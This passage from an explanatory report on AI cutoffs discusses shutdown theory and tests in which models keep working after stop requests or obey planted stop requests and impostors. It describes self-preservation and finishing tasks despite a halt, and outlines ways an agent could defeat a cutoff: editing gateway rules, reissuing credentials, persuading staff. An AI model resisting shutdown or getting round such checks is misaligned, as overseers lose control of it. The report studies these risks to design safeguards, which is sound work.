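For copies that have spread this widely, Barnett and colleagues consider shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons, and launching large cyberattacks. They are unsure whether any of these would succeed, and all three would cut off people who have nothing to do with the AI system. Prevention looks much more feasible. A developer can protect its weights from theft and offer the model only through its own servers. Cloud companies can check who is renting their computers, which makes it harder for a stray copy to get more of them.

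## Whether the AI system can defeat the cutoff

The fourth condition is that the AI system cannot defeat the cutoff. Whether a system defeats it depends on whether it would act to keep itself running and, separately, whether it could.

Most of the theory concerns whether an AI system would be willing to defeat a cutoff, but a cutoff depends mainly on whether the system is able to. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) illustrates the difference with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero has no information about being switched off and no means of preventing it, so its goals don't affect whether its owners can stop it. An agent that can run commands on a company's servers might be able to interfere, and then its goals do matter.

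### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine in the model aims only to do what is best for a person, but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

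Suppose the action would be worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits and the person judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine therefore does better if its off switch works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could turn out either way.

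If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below one third. The more confident the machine is, the more reliable the person must be for waiting to be better. If the machine puts the chance of a good outcome at 99%, acting at once is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. Acting without waiting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident machine would have the same reason to bypass a competent operator.

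The result also holds only if the machine's sole goal is the person's benefit, since a machine with some other goal has no use for the person's judgement. The person's decision must also be the machine's only source of information. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the machine may have a reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. Developers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

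Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, identify a problem with how developers teach models what people prefer. Developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them say that the two can't be compared. Someone forced to choose may choose differently on another day. The model would then learn that people's judgement is unreliable, which weakens its reason to wait for their decision.

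### Learning from interruptions

A program that learns by trial and error might come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it any reason to value its own survival. If it expects rewards from a sequence of actions that people keep interrupting, it may learn to disable the button that stops it, according to *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), a post from MIRI, an AI safety research institute. In the paper itself, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that would learn neither to prevent nor to seek interruptions, and they proved that some common learning methods already meet this standard.

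Suppose a program can do a job in two ways. The first earns a reward of 10, but an operator halts it half the time, and it earns nothing when halted. The second earns 7 and is out of the operator's sight. A method called Sarsa updates its estimates using the action that actually came next, including a halt, so it values the first way at 5 and switches to the second. Another method, Q-learning, updates its estimates as if the best available action had come next, so it still values the first way at 10 and keeps using it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change. They extended the result to an idealised learner that no real computer could run.

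The proof covers what a program learns from being interrupted. It doesn't cover a program that already has information about off switches and takes them into account when it plans. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about off switches.

### The shutdown theorems

Thornley's three theorems do cover planning. They concern a trained agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button.

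Thornley's first theorem shows that an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. The proof requires six conditions, most of which a competent planner would meet, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. The condition most open to dispute is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering, not about the tampering itself.

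According to the second theorem, a useful agent will usually have a preference about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. It runs for a short or a long time, discovers between zero and five facts, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose that it can also rank any two outcomes, or count them as equal, and that its rankings are consistent. Then each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run. So the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one, which gives it a reason to influence when it shuts down.

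According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it would sacrifice to prevent a shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would give up today's 50 if doing so prevented a shutdown and let it discover the 101. But an agent with no patience would not be very useful.

This shows that an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must break at least one of the conditions, not that every capable agent will resist. Thornley looked for a condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to break, and where breaking it would clearly help, but found none.

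Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end badly, so an agent that gives weight to human welfare should change its estimate of what will happen. An agent that respects people's wishes would also not be indifferent to tampering with the button after someone asked it to stop.

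This resembles the argument of the off-switch game and needs the same assumption about the agent's goals. Thornley accepts that developers could try to train an agent to avoid tampering, but he objects that they could not be confident that the aversion covered methods they had never tested, or that it would hold if the agent found an unusually large gain from tampering. Thorstad criticizes using the theorems to argue that AI could cause human extinction, and he is right that this argument needs further premises. But a company about to give an agent access to its bank account needs positive assurance, which Thorstad's reply doesn't provide.

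A related dispute concerns agents in situations unlike those they were trained in. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, proved that if a sufficiently patient agent has learned a goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two of the rewards gives a goal that favours continuing to run. Thorstad objects to the assumption that training makes all such goals equally likely. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. That seems a good reason to expect less resistance than the theorem implies, though it doesn't show how much less.

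Thornley's own proposal is an agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a small grid. The agents collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had, but chose almost at random whether to press a button that gave them more time. Thorstad thinks this design gives up too much, because the agents would still choose at random even if a longer run could earn them far more.

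The definition of "does not resist shutdown" in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) allows an agent to resist for a while, or to influence the decision improperly, as long as it shuts down eventually. The paper acknowledges this and points to a stricter definition by Carey and Everitt. Under the looser definition, the company's faulty agent could keep paying out €9,000 a second while it delayed shutdown.

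### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues offer a solution to the problem Thornley posed. They begin with an agent that gets a fixed bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down. If the bonus is 100 and each further task is worth 10, an agent with 11 tasks left gains more by carrying on. Any finite bonus fails if the job is long enough. An infinite bonus fails too, because every option that includes it is infinitely good, so the agent can't choose between them.

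Under the proposed solution, the agent first ranks options by whether they follow the person's instruction about shutdown, and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh an instruction to stop. The same rule keeps the agent from shutting itself down when nobody has asked it to.

An agent may not learn this ranking from examples. If the examples don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the agent will learn either that running is always better or that stopping always is. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the ranking into the agent, but leave how to do so for future work.

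Benavoli and colleagues' solution also needs equipment outside the agent. A pilot can safely switch off an aircraft's autopilot because the pilot can then fly the plane. Similarly, they write, designers must ensure that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

### How models respond to a request to stop

In tests, some AI models have interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down. Thorstad cautions that the most comprehensive study used a single task in which continuing to work harmed nobody, and that clearer instructions later removed the behaviour in three leading models.

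*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied and realistic situations. Each test inserted a request to stop into a record of unfinished programming work and gave the model a way to check that the request carried the operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models did not stop in 0.8%, 1.4% or 3.6% of responses, depending on which of three collections the work came from. No model stopped every time, and the worst result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on one collection.

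Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the signature. In one case, Kimi K3 postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. This looks more like trying to finish the task than self-preservation, but it can still defeat the cutoff. For example, a payment agent that finishes its batch of invoices before stopping will make the payments the cutoff was meant to prevent.

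KillBench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests text that tells an agent to halt, a method that depends even more on the model's response. On average, their best text immediately halted 47% of the harmful runs that reached it, and a plain command to stop halted 46%. The average across all four texts was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. Anyone who runs an agent for a harmful purpose can also counter the method with a simple prior instruction to ignore such text. When Lee and colleagues gave agents such instructions, the success rate fell from 57% to 16% for their best text and from 63% to 8% for the plain command.

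The halting text also stopped much legitimate work. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of a set of harmless tasks without any halting text, 22% with the best text and less than 1% with the plain command. KillBench did not test cutoffs at the model's provider or on the network, so its results are not evidence against those. The results suggest that a website owner with no control over an agent's tools or servers has no reliable way to stop it.

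### Keeping the cutoff out of the agent's reach

The company doesn't have to settle these questions about willingness if the agent has no way to affect the cutoff. It can check that by looking at the agent's permissions, which is much easier than predicting how a model will behave.

Suppose the payment agent runs under an administrator's account. If an operator revokes its bank credential, the agent can use that account to issue a new one, and if the operator sets the gateway to deny payments, the agent can edit the gateway's rules. It might do this without ill intent, by treating the missing credential as an ordinary fault and repairing it. The company should therefore make sure the agent's account can't change the gateway, issue credentials, restart the agent's process or edit the logs that its monitors read. If the cutoff is a dead-man's switch, the agent must not be able to renew its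 own permission either.

Many agents have far wider permissions than that. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents could run any command on their own virtual machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit the files containing their own operating instructions. If the only safeguard is a line in those files telling the agent to stop when its owner says so, the agent can delete the line.

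One of these agents, called Ash, also showed that an agent's willingness to stop is not enough. After a researcher pressed it to leave a chat server, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It still responded whenever someone new addressed it, because each message triggered another response and Ash could not block messages.

The permissions that matter include any the agent could obtain. It might find an administrator's password in a file, use a helper agent with wider access, or persuade an employee to restore its own access. Thornley's list of possible methods includes misleading arguments, promises and threats. A company can't prevent persuasion by changing a setting, but it can require two people to approve any restoration of access after a halt, and tell both of them why the halt happened. Software barriers can also have unknown flaws, as OpenAI found in July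 2026 when its agents escaped from a test environment meant to contain them.

### What a second safeguard adds

Any one barrier may have a flaw, so the company will want at least two. Suppose the gateway fails to block the agent one time in 100, and revoking the bank credential also fails to block it one time in 100. If the two fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000.

Safeguards often share a weakness, however. Both of these might depend on the same administrator's account, the same cloud service or the same database of permissions. One fault or attack that disables several safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause. The chance that both fail is then

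0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

or roughly one in 900. The second safeguard still helps, but it is less than a tenth as useful as the simple multiplication suggests.

Adding a third safeguard helps very little if it is open to the same shared cause, because all three would fail together about one time in 1,000. Making the first two more different is better. If they shared only a hundredth of their failures, both would fail together about one time in 5,000. For instance, the company could run its own gateway but have the bank enforce a separate daily limit that nobody at the company can raise without calling the bank.

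These figures describe random failures, but an agent can keep trying to get through. If a single safeguard fails 1% of the time, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The chance is about 10% against the two safeguards that share a tenth of their failures, and about 1% against two fully independent ones. A capable agent might do better by looking for the shared weakness instead of trying at random. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor measure of how well the safeguards would withstand an attack.

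In 2017 attackers used malicious software, later named Triton, against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers served as the plant's cutoff, shutting down the process when it became dangerous. They were separate from the computers that normally ran the plant, and each had three processors that checked one another, so that a random fault in one would not disable the controller. But this redundancy gave little protection against the attackers, who reached a computer that engineers used to program the controllers and could use it to change the software on all three processors at once.

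The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attack was discovered because the attackers apparently made a mistake. An internal check failed, and because the controllers were designed to fail closed, some of them went into their safe state and the plant shut down. An AI company could install a similar switch that no software can operate, and routinely inspect it to confirm that it is in the right position.

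### Stop orders from impostors

A cutoff can also fail in the opposite way, by stopping the system for someone who has no right to use the cutoff. This is an accepted risk on escalators, where, as Perez notes, anyone may press the stop button and an unnecessary stop can injure riders. Many more people can reach an AI agent that takes orders by email or chat than can reach an escalator, most of them remotely.

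Shapira and colleagues tested this on Ash. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account number was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the impostor as its owner. When ordered to shut down the system, Ash complied, according to the case summary, though a caption says only that it began preparing a shutdown. Ash also deleted its own memory and instruction files and gave the impostor administrative access.

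In another of their cases, someone persuaded Ash to follow rules kept in an online document and later added an instruction to get other agents to shut down, which Ash tried to do. An agent that can stop other agents gives an attacker an indirect way to stop them, so the company should give agents that power only when it has a specific need to.

More cautious models do not solve the problem. Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues gave the same seven models stop requests as plain text. They also planted a false stop request in files and search results that each model read while working.

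| Model | Did not stop after a genuine request | Stopped after a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The models that best resisted the planted request were mostly the ones that ignored genuine requests from their operators. This pattern is expected, because a model that sees only text has no good way to tell a real order from a false one. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, though, because the planted request always used the same wording and the genuine requests used six different wordings. With signatures available, Fable 5 stopped after essentially every genuine request on the same tasks, and Kimi K3's failure rate fell to 3.9%.

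Taking the check away from the model would be safer still. A small program outside the agent can receive the stop order, verify the signature and revoke the agent's credentials without the model seeing the message. The order should name the agent and, like a licence for one of Petrie's chips, carry a number that is valid only once.

The program also needs a rule for orders it can't verify. By the earlier calculation, halting the payment agent is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is at least 2.7%. The program should therefore hold payments as soon as a stop order arrives and check the signature while they wait. If the signature is false, it can release the payments after a delay of a few seconds. A stranger could still keep the agent idle by sending false orders all day, so the company should accept stop orders only through a channel that outsiders can't reach. By contrast, the program should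 restart the agent only after verifying the signature on the restart order.

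## When stopping is itself dangerous

The fifth condition is that halting does less harm than continuing. The payment agent usually meets it, because most suppliers can wait a day for their money. But a system may also be doing something that nobody thinks about until the system stops.

On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive, according to Perez. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put the fire out by using the locomotive's emergency fuel cut-off, and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. The railway couldn't reach anyone with locomotive experience, so it sent a track foreman.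 With every locomotive shut down, air slowly leaked from the brakes, according to the board's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. Just before 1 a.m. the train rolled away towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people.

Cutting the fuel was the right response to the fire, but the engine had also been keeping the brakes on.

### The safe state

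Once its engine stopped, the train was no longer in a safe state. A safe state is one in which a halted system and everything that depends on it can remain without further harm. *Safe State*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, defines the term as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", quoting a technical report by the standards body ISO. This definition is nearly circular, but its notes are more useful. A process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states, and some states stay safe only while something continuously controls the process. A state that is safe in one respect may also increase another danger, as stopping the engine did.

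The EU AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state". Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including the Act, and found none that defines the term. A company therefore has to write its own definition for each agent. For the payment agent, a safe state might mean that no instruction is waiting to be sent, the accounts match the bank's records, and wages can reach employees another way.

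### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's robots, and Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same three from the American standard NFPA 79. The right-hand column applies the categories to the payment agent.

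| Category | The machine | The payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | An operator ends its process and revokes its credentials at once |
| 1 | Uses its power to stop in a controlled way, then loses power | The current payment is completed or cancelled, and then the agent loses its credentials |
| 2 | Stops in a controlled way and keeps its power | The agent pauses with its credentials intact |

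Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop and says that a risk assessment should determine which category to use. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger, but category 2 is only for changing a machine's operating mode. The same caution makes sense for agents, because a paused agent that still holds the bank credential can pay again as soon as a fault or a new message restarts it.

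A category 1 stop relies on the machine's own motors to bring it to rest. An agent under suspicion should not manage its own shutdown this way, because it could use the time to make more payments. A separate program should complete or cancel the current payment while the gateway denies every other request.

Cutting the power may not make even a simple machine safe. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that a stopped part not drift dangerously and that a lifted load not fall if the power fails. It also lets some circuits stay connected, for example to hold parts in place or protect information. Similarly, the company should keep its logging and payment record systems running after cutting off the agent.

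### An escalator, a chemical plant and a railway

Perez compares three older technologies that pose different problems when stopped. An escalator can usually stop at once. In 2026 an escalator in Massachusetts killed a man, and the transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the stop button. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. But an abrupt stop can throw riders off balance, so Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres).

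A chemical plant has to shut down in a particular order. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive materials, and a sudden halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Under U.S. law, even a federal court order that halts an operation because of imminent danger must let the necessary workers stay to shut the plant down "in a safe and orderly manner".

A stopped train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the rear guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first. On the way he placed detonators, small explosive charges that a passing wheel would set off to warn the next driver. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop or carry on to the next platform, where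 people can get out safely.

How to stop a software agent safely depends on what it is doing. If it has nothing in progress, an operator can stop it immediately. If it is halfway through moving a database, the order of the shutdown steps matters. If other programs depend on it, they need a warning. For example, if an operator stops a payment agent without warning the purchasing agent that relies on it, the purchasing agent might keep ordering from suppliers that nobody is paying.

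People also need to be told about the stop. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

### Payments and databases caught halfway

Suppose the agent records an €18,000 payment in the company's accounts, and an operator ends its process before it contacts the bank. The accounts show the supplier as paid, so nobody will pay the invoice until the supplier complains. If the agent instead contacts the bank first, stopping it before it updates the accounts leaves the payment unrecorded, and the agent may pay again after it restarts.

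A safer method is to record the payment as pending, send it with a unique number, and mark it as paid only when the bank confirms it. After a halt, a program can check every pending number with the bank. The bank can also reject a second instruction with the same number.

Halting an agent partway through a database move can leave both databases incomplete. Suppose the agent is moving a million customer records and deletes each old record as soon as it has copied it. If it stops after 600,000, the old database has only 400,000 records left, and any program that reads it will find most customers missing. The agent should copy all the records first, and another program should compare the two sets before anyone deletes the old one. Then at least one set is complete whenever the agent is halted.

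A checkpoint is a saved state from which a job can resume. If the agent saves one every 10,000 records and stops at record 604,000, it has to repeat only 4,000. But a checkpoint restores only what the company's own systems saved. An agent restored to a checkpoint from an hour ago has no record of the payments it has made since, and it may make them again.

If the company can't restore the earlier state, it may be able to use a compensating transaction, a second action that offsets the first. For example, if the agent has ordered parts and booked a truck to collect them, a recovery program can cancel the truck and then the order, perhaps for a €200 fee. The program needs a list of completed steps that the agent can't alter. It also needs its own credentials, because revoking a shared credential would stop the repair along with the agent.

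The company can also hand the work to a simpler system. Electropedia's *safe fall-back state* (2017) defines a type of safe state in which equipment responds to a fault by continuing with fewer functions. A basic program could pay wages from last month's list. It would leave out new employees and might pay people who had left, but most employees would receive their wages.

None of these methods can recover money that a fraudster has already withdrawn, or the hours a patient spent waiting while staff rebuilt a schedule.

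### When a hospital or a town depends on the system

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to assign beds, operating theatres and nurses, and a water company uses one to schedule its pumps. A gateway checks every change that either system requests. One night the checking software crashes.

| Response | Hospital | Water network |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | The last approved schedule stands, and staff place new patients by hand | New commands do not reach the pumps |
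| Fail open | New patients get beds, but a wrongly cancelled operation also goes through | Water keeps flowing, but a harmful command also reaches the pumps |
| Reduced permissions | The system can assign empty beds but cannot cancel operations or move intensive-care patients | The system can adjust the pumps within fixed limits on pressure and tank level |

Failing closed is safe for a while, but how long depends on what the equipment does without new commands. Suppose the town's tank contains 2,000 cubic metres of water, with room for 900 more, and the town uses 500 an hour. If the pumps stop, the tank runs dry in four hours. If they keep their last setting, which was adding a net 300 cubic metres an hour, the tank overflows in three. An ordinary float switch, which starts a pump when the tank is low and stops it when the tank is full, could keep the water flowing much longer, though probably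 at a higher electricity cost.

Failing open keeps the service running, but an attacker who knows this can bypass the check by crashing it. Failing open makes sense for actions where silence is more dangerous than a mistake, such as calling a doctor to a patient who is getting worse. The hospital should therefore choose a response for each type of action rather than one for the whole system. The 1898 railway rules failed closed when the lack of a signal was ambiguous. A driver who ran over a detonator and then saw no further signal had to assume danger.

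Reduced permissions seem best for most scheduling, but the gateway cannot enforce the reduced limits if the gateway itself has failed, so the hospital's database or the pump controllers have to enforce them separately. If staff suspect the AI system itself, and not just the check, they should switch to the simpler system.

A good fallback also makes people more willing to use the cutoff. Suppose a harmful action would cost €300,000 and a needless halt €200,000. By the earlier cost formula, a halt is worthwhile only if the probability of harm exceeds 40%. If a tested fallback reduces the cost of a needless halt to €10,000, the threshold falls to about 3%.

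Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service while an AI system is down, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. He finds no such requirement in existing continuity rules or AI laws. Essential services can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI, as when a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

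Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the fallback has to be independent of whatever failed. On 18 November 2025 an oversized file crashed the bot-detection software at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic. Requests that depended on the check failed instead of passing through unchecked, and many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. A hospital that kept one as the backup for the other could have lost both. Outages can also last much longer than a few hours, as in June 2026, when customers of Claude Fable 5 had no access to it for more than two weeks. An outage is in effect an unplanned category 0 stop, and a company can use one to find out whether its fallback works.

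### Needless stops

If a system is easy to stop, people will sometimes stop it needlessly. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. People may weaken a safeguard to avoid such disruption. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. After the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told investigators that managers had kept the general alarm from sounding automatically so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

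Frequent alarms can also mislead people who leave them switched on. In 2014, operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, blamed high-pressure alarms on a common, long-standing condensate problem. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

This is a serious objection to cutoffs that trigger easily. The usual reply is that a stop can be narrow and graded. At the earlier rate of 29 false alarms a day, an agent that halts for 30 minutes each time loses 14.5 hours a day. If each alarm holds only the flagged job for a two-minute review, the reviews take 58 minutes in total. After several suspicious payments in a row, the cutoff could block all new suppliers. If the agent tried to alter the logs, the cutoff could skip the milder steps and revoke the agent's credentials.

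Grading makes each false alarm less harmful but doesn't reduce the number of them, so the monitor still has to improve. Similarly, the ISO report that defines the safe state recommends that when engineers set the maximum rate of needless shutdowns for an industrial safety system, they account for any other danger those shutdowns increase. The Machinery Regulation adds two requirements for guards that would suit an agent's gateway. Guards must not be easy to bypass, and they must let people do essential work, if possible without disabling the guards.

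### What to check before restart

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires a stop to hold until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine automatically, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. IDEC, which makes emergency-stop switches, quotes a further rule that the machine's instructions must tell people to look for the reason for the stop before they release the switch.

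Aviation regulators also make restart depend on evidence. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020 with a directive specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Perez notes that the return did not depend on finishing the accident investigation. An investigation may take years, and passengers mainly need proof that the danger is gone, so this seems a sensible standard for AI agents too.

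Perez found no AI instrument that says who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. For the payment agent, the company could require the following checks:

1. Someone has found the cause of the halt and removed it, or has blocked the route by which it could do harm again.
2. The accounts agree with the bank's records. Any payment whose status is still unknown stays on hold.
3. The agent's saved state is clean. If a malicious invoice caused the fault, a checkpoint made after the agent read it may still contain the instructions.
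4. The cutoff works. The gateway denies a test payment, the bank rejects the old credential, and nobody has left a temporary bypass in place.
5. Staff have reviewed the waiting work. Some approvals may be out of date, and the fallback program may already have paid some of the bills.
6. The agent restarts with a small share of the work. If 600 invoices built up during the halt, an agent that pays one every two seconds would clear them in 20 minutes, too quickly for anyone to notice that the repair had failed.

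## Refusal criteria and how they work with a cutoff

Each of these restart checks includes a refusal criterion, a rule for when to say no. For example, if nobody knows whether a payment went through, the company keeps it on hold. The criterion needs a cutoff behind it because an agent may keep trying after a refusal. Without a criterion for using the cutoff, people have to decide in the middle of an emergency whether things are bad enough to stop, as Knight Capital's staff did.

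### Who refuses, and what enforces the refusal

A model, a gateway and a person can all refuse the same deletion.

| Refusal | Who decides | What enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines the request | The model, as its developer trained it | Nothing outside the model | The model misjudges the request, or an attacker's hidden instructions change its output |
| The gateway denies the action | Whoever wrote the gateway's rules | The gateway, for every action that passes through it | The rule misses the case, or the agent uses another route |
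| A person or institution withholds permission | A manager, an executive or a board | A gateway or credential that depends on the permission, or else only the organisation's own discipline | Nobody answers, someone approves without reading, or the organisation gives way under pressure |

The model's refusal is the weakest of these safeguards, but it can catch problems that nobody anticipated. If an archive contains letters from a lawyer, a good model may detect them and pause for confirmation before deleting anything. A gateway rule that checks only the age of the files would allow the deletion.

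Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to take special care with destructive actions, because a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. OpenAI tells its models, in its Model Spec as of late 2025, to control the side effects of their actions and to prefer reversible steps. Such rules make this caution more likely but don't guarantee it, as the AgentAbstain tests showed.

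Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a refusal to act differently from a refusal to stop. Claude may decline a task it objects to, but under Anthropic's constitution it should not resist people who want to correct it or shut it down. OpenAI's rules forbid a model to adopt evading shutdown as a goal of its own. This distinction seems right for a cutoff, because a model that wrongly refuses to delete an archive only leaves some storage in use, whereas one that wrongly refuses to stop deleting it could destroy the archive.

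An institution's refusal can cover a whole model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its latest model to strengthen its safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company can easily enforce such a decision before release because outsiders don't yet have access to the model.

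### What makes a criterion usable

Suppose the company with the payment agent writes this rule for deletions: "The agent must not delete important records without appropriate human oversight." Few people would disagree with the rule, but a gateway can't apply it, and employees could argue indefinitely about what it means.

A better version would read:

> The gateway holds any request that would bring the agent's permanent deletions above 100 customer records in a day. The records manager, or the deputy if the manager is away, may approve the request within 24 hours, after checking that no lawsuit or legal duty requires the records. If neither approves it in time, the gateway denies it. The gateway logs the request, the answer, the name of the person who gave it and the time.

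A program can check a limit on the number of records deleted because it can count them, but it can't reliably tell which records are important. The limit applies to the day's total, so the agent can't get around it by splitting a large deletion into small ones.

The rule also names the person who decides, because a phrase like "appropriate human oversight" lets each employee assume that a colleague is checking. It names a deputy too, so that when that person is on holiday, the company's work isn't blocked and no one is tempted to switch the rule off.

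The deadline has to come before the action becomes irreversible. This is easy to arrange when the gateway holds a request, because the action doesn't run while the request waits. It matters more with soft deletion, because an objection can't bring back the hidden records once they have been erased.

A criterion also needs a default for when nobody answers. By the earlier figures, one deletion in 10,000 is wrongful and a wrongful one costs €1 million, so letting an unanswered request through costs €100 on average. Keeping the archive costs €1,000 a month, or about €33 a day, so denying the request is cheaper if someone can look at it again the next day. But if a customer has a legal right to have their data erased by a certain date, a silent denial may break the law, so the rule should send such requests to a second person well before that date.

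The record lets someone check whether the refusals are real. A manager who approves the deletion of 80,000 records two seconds after the request arrives probably hasn't read the request.

Anthropic's six-week delay meets some of these tests because it has a date and someone to make the decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". But nobody outside the company can observe whether its leaders are satisfied, and a longer delay appears to need a new decision, so release is the default. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets an even looser condition. Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

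One argument for criteria that rely on judgement is that nobody can list every sign of danger in a technology that is still changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. But a company that has to rely on judgement can still name who will decide, set a date for the decision, and commit to a delay if no decision is reached.

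### The agent asks to delete an archive

The company also needs a rule that connects the refusal to the cutoff. Once the gateway has denied a deletion, it refuses every other request that would remove the same records. At the second such request, a separate program revokes all of the agent's credentials. Identical repeats don't count, because ordinary software often resends a request after a network fault.

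1. On Tuesday at 10:00 the agent asks to delete an archive of 80,000 old customer records to save storage costs. The gateway holds the request and notifies the records manager and the deputy.
2. By 10:00 on Wednesday neither has answered. The gateway denies the request and returns the reason to the agent.
3. At 10:01 the agent asks to delete the first 100 records. This would be within the daily limit, but they belong to the same archive, so the gateway refuses.
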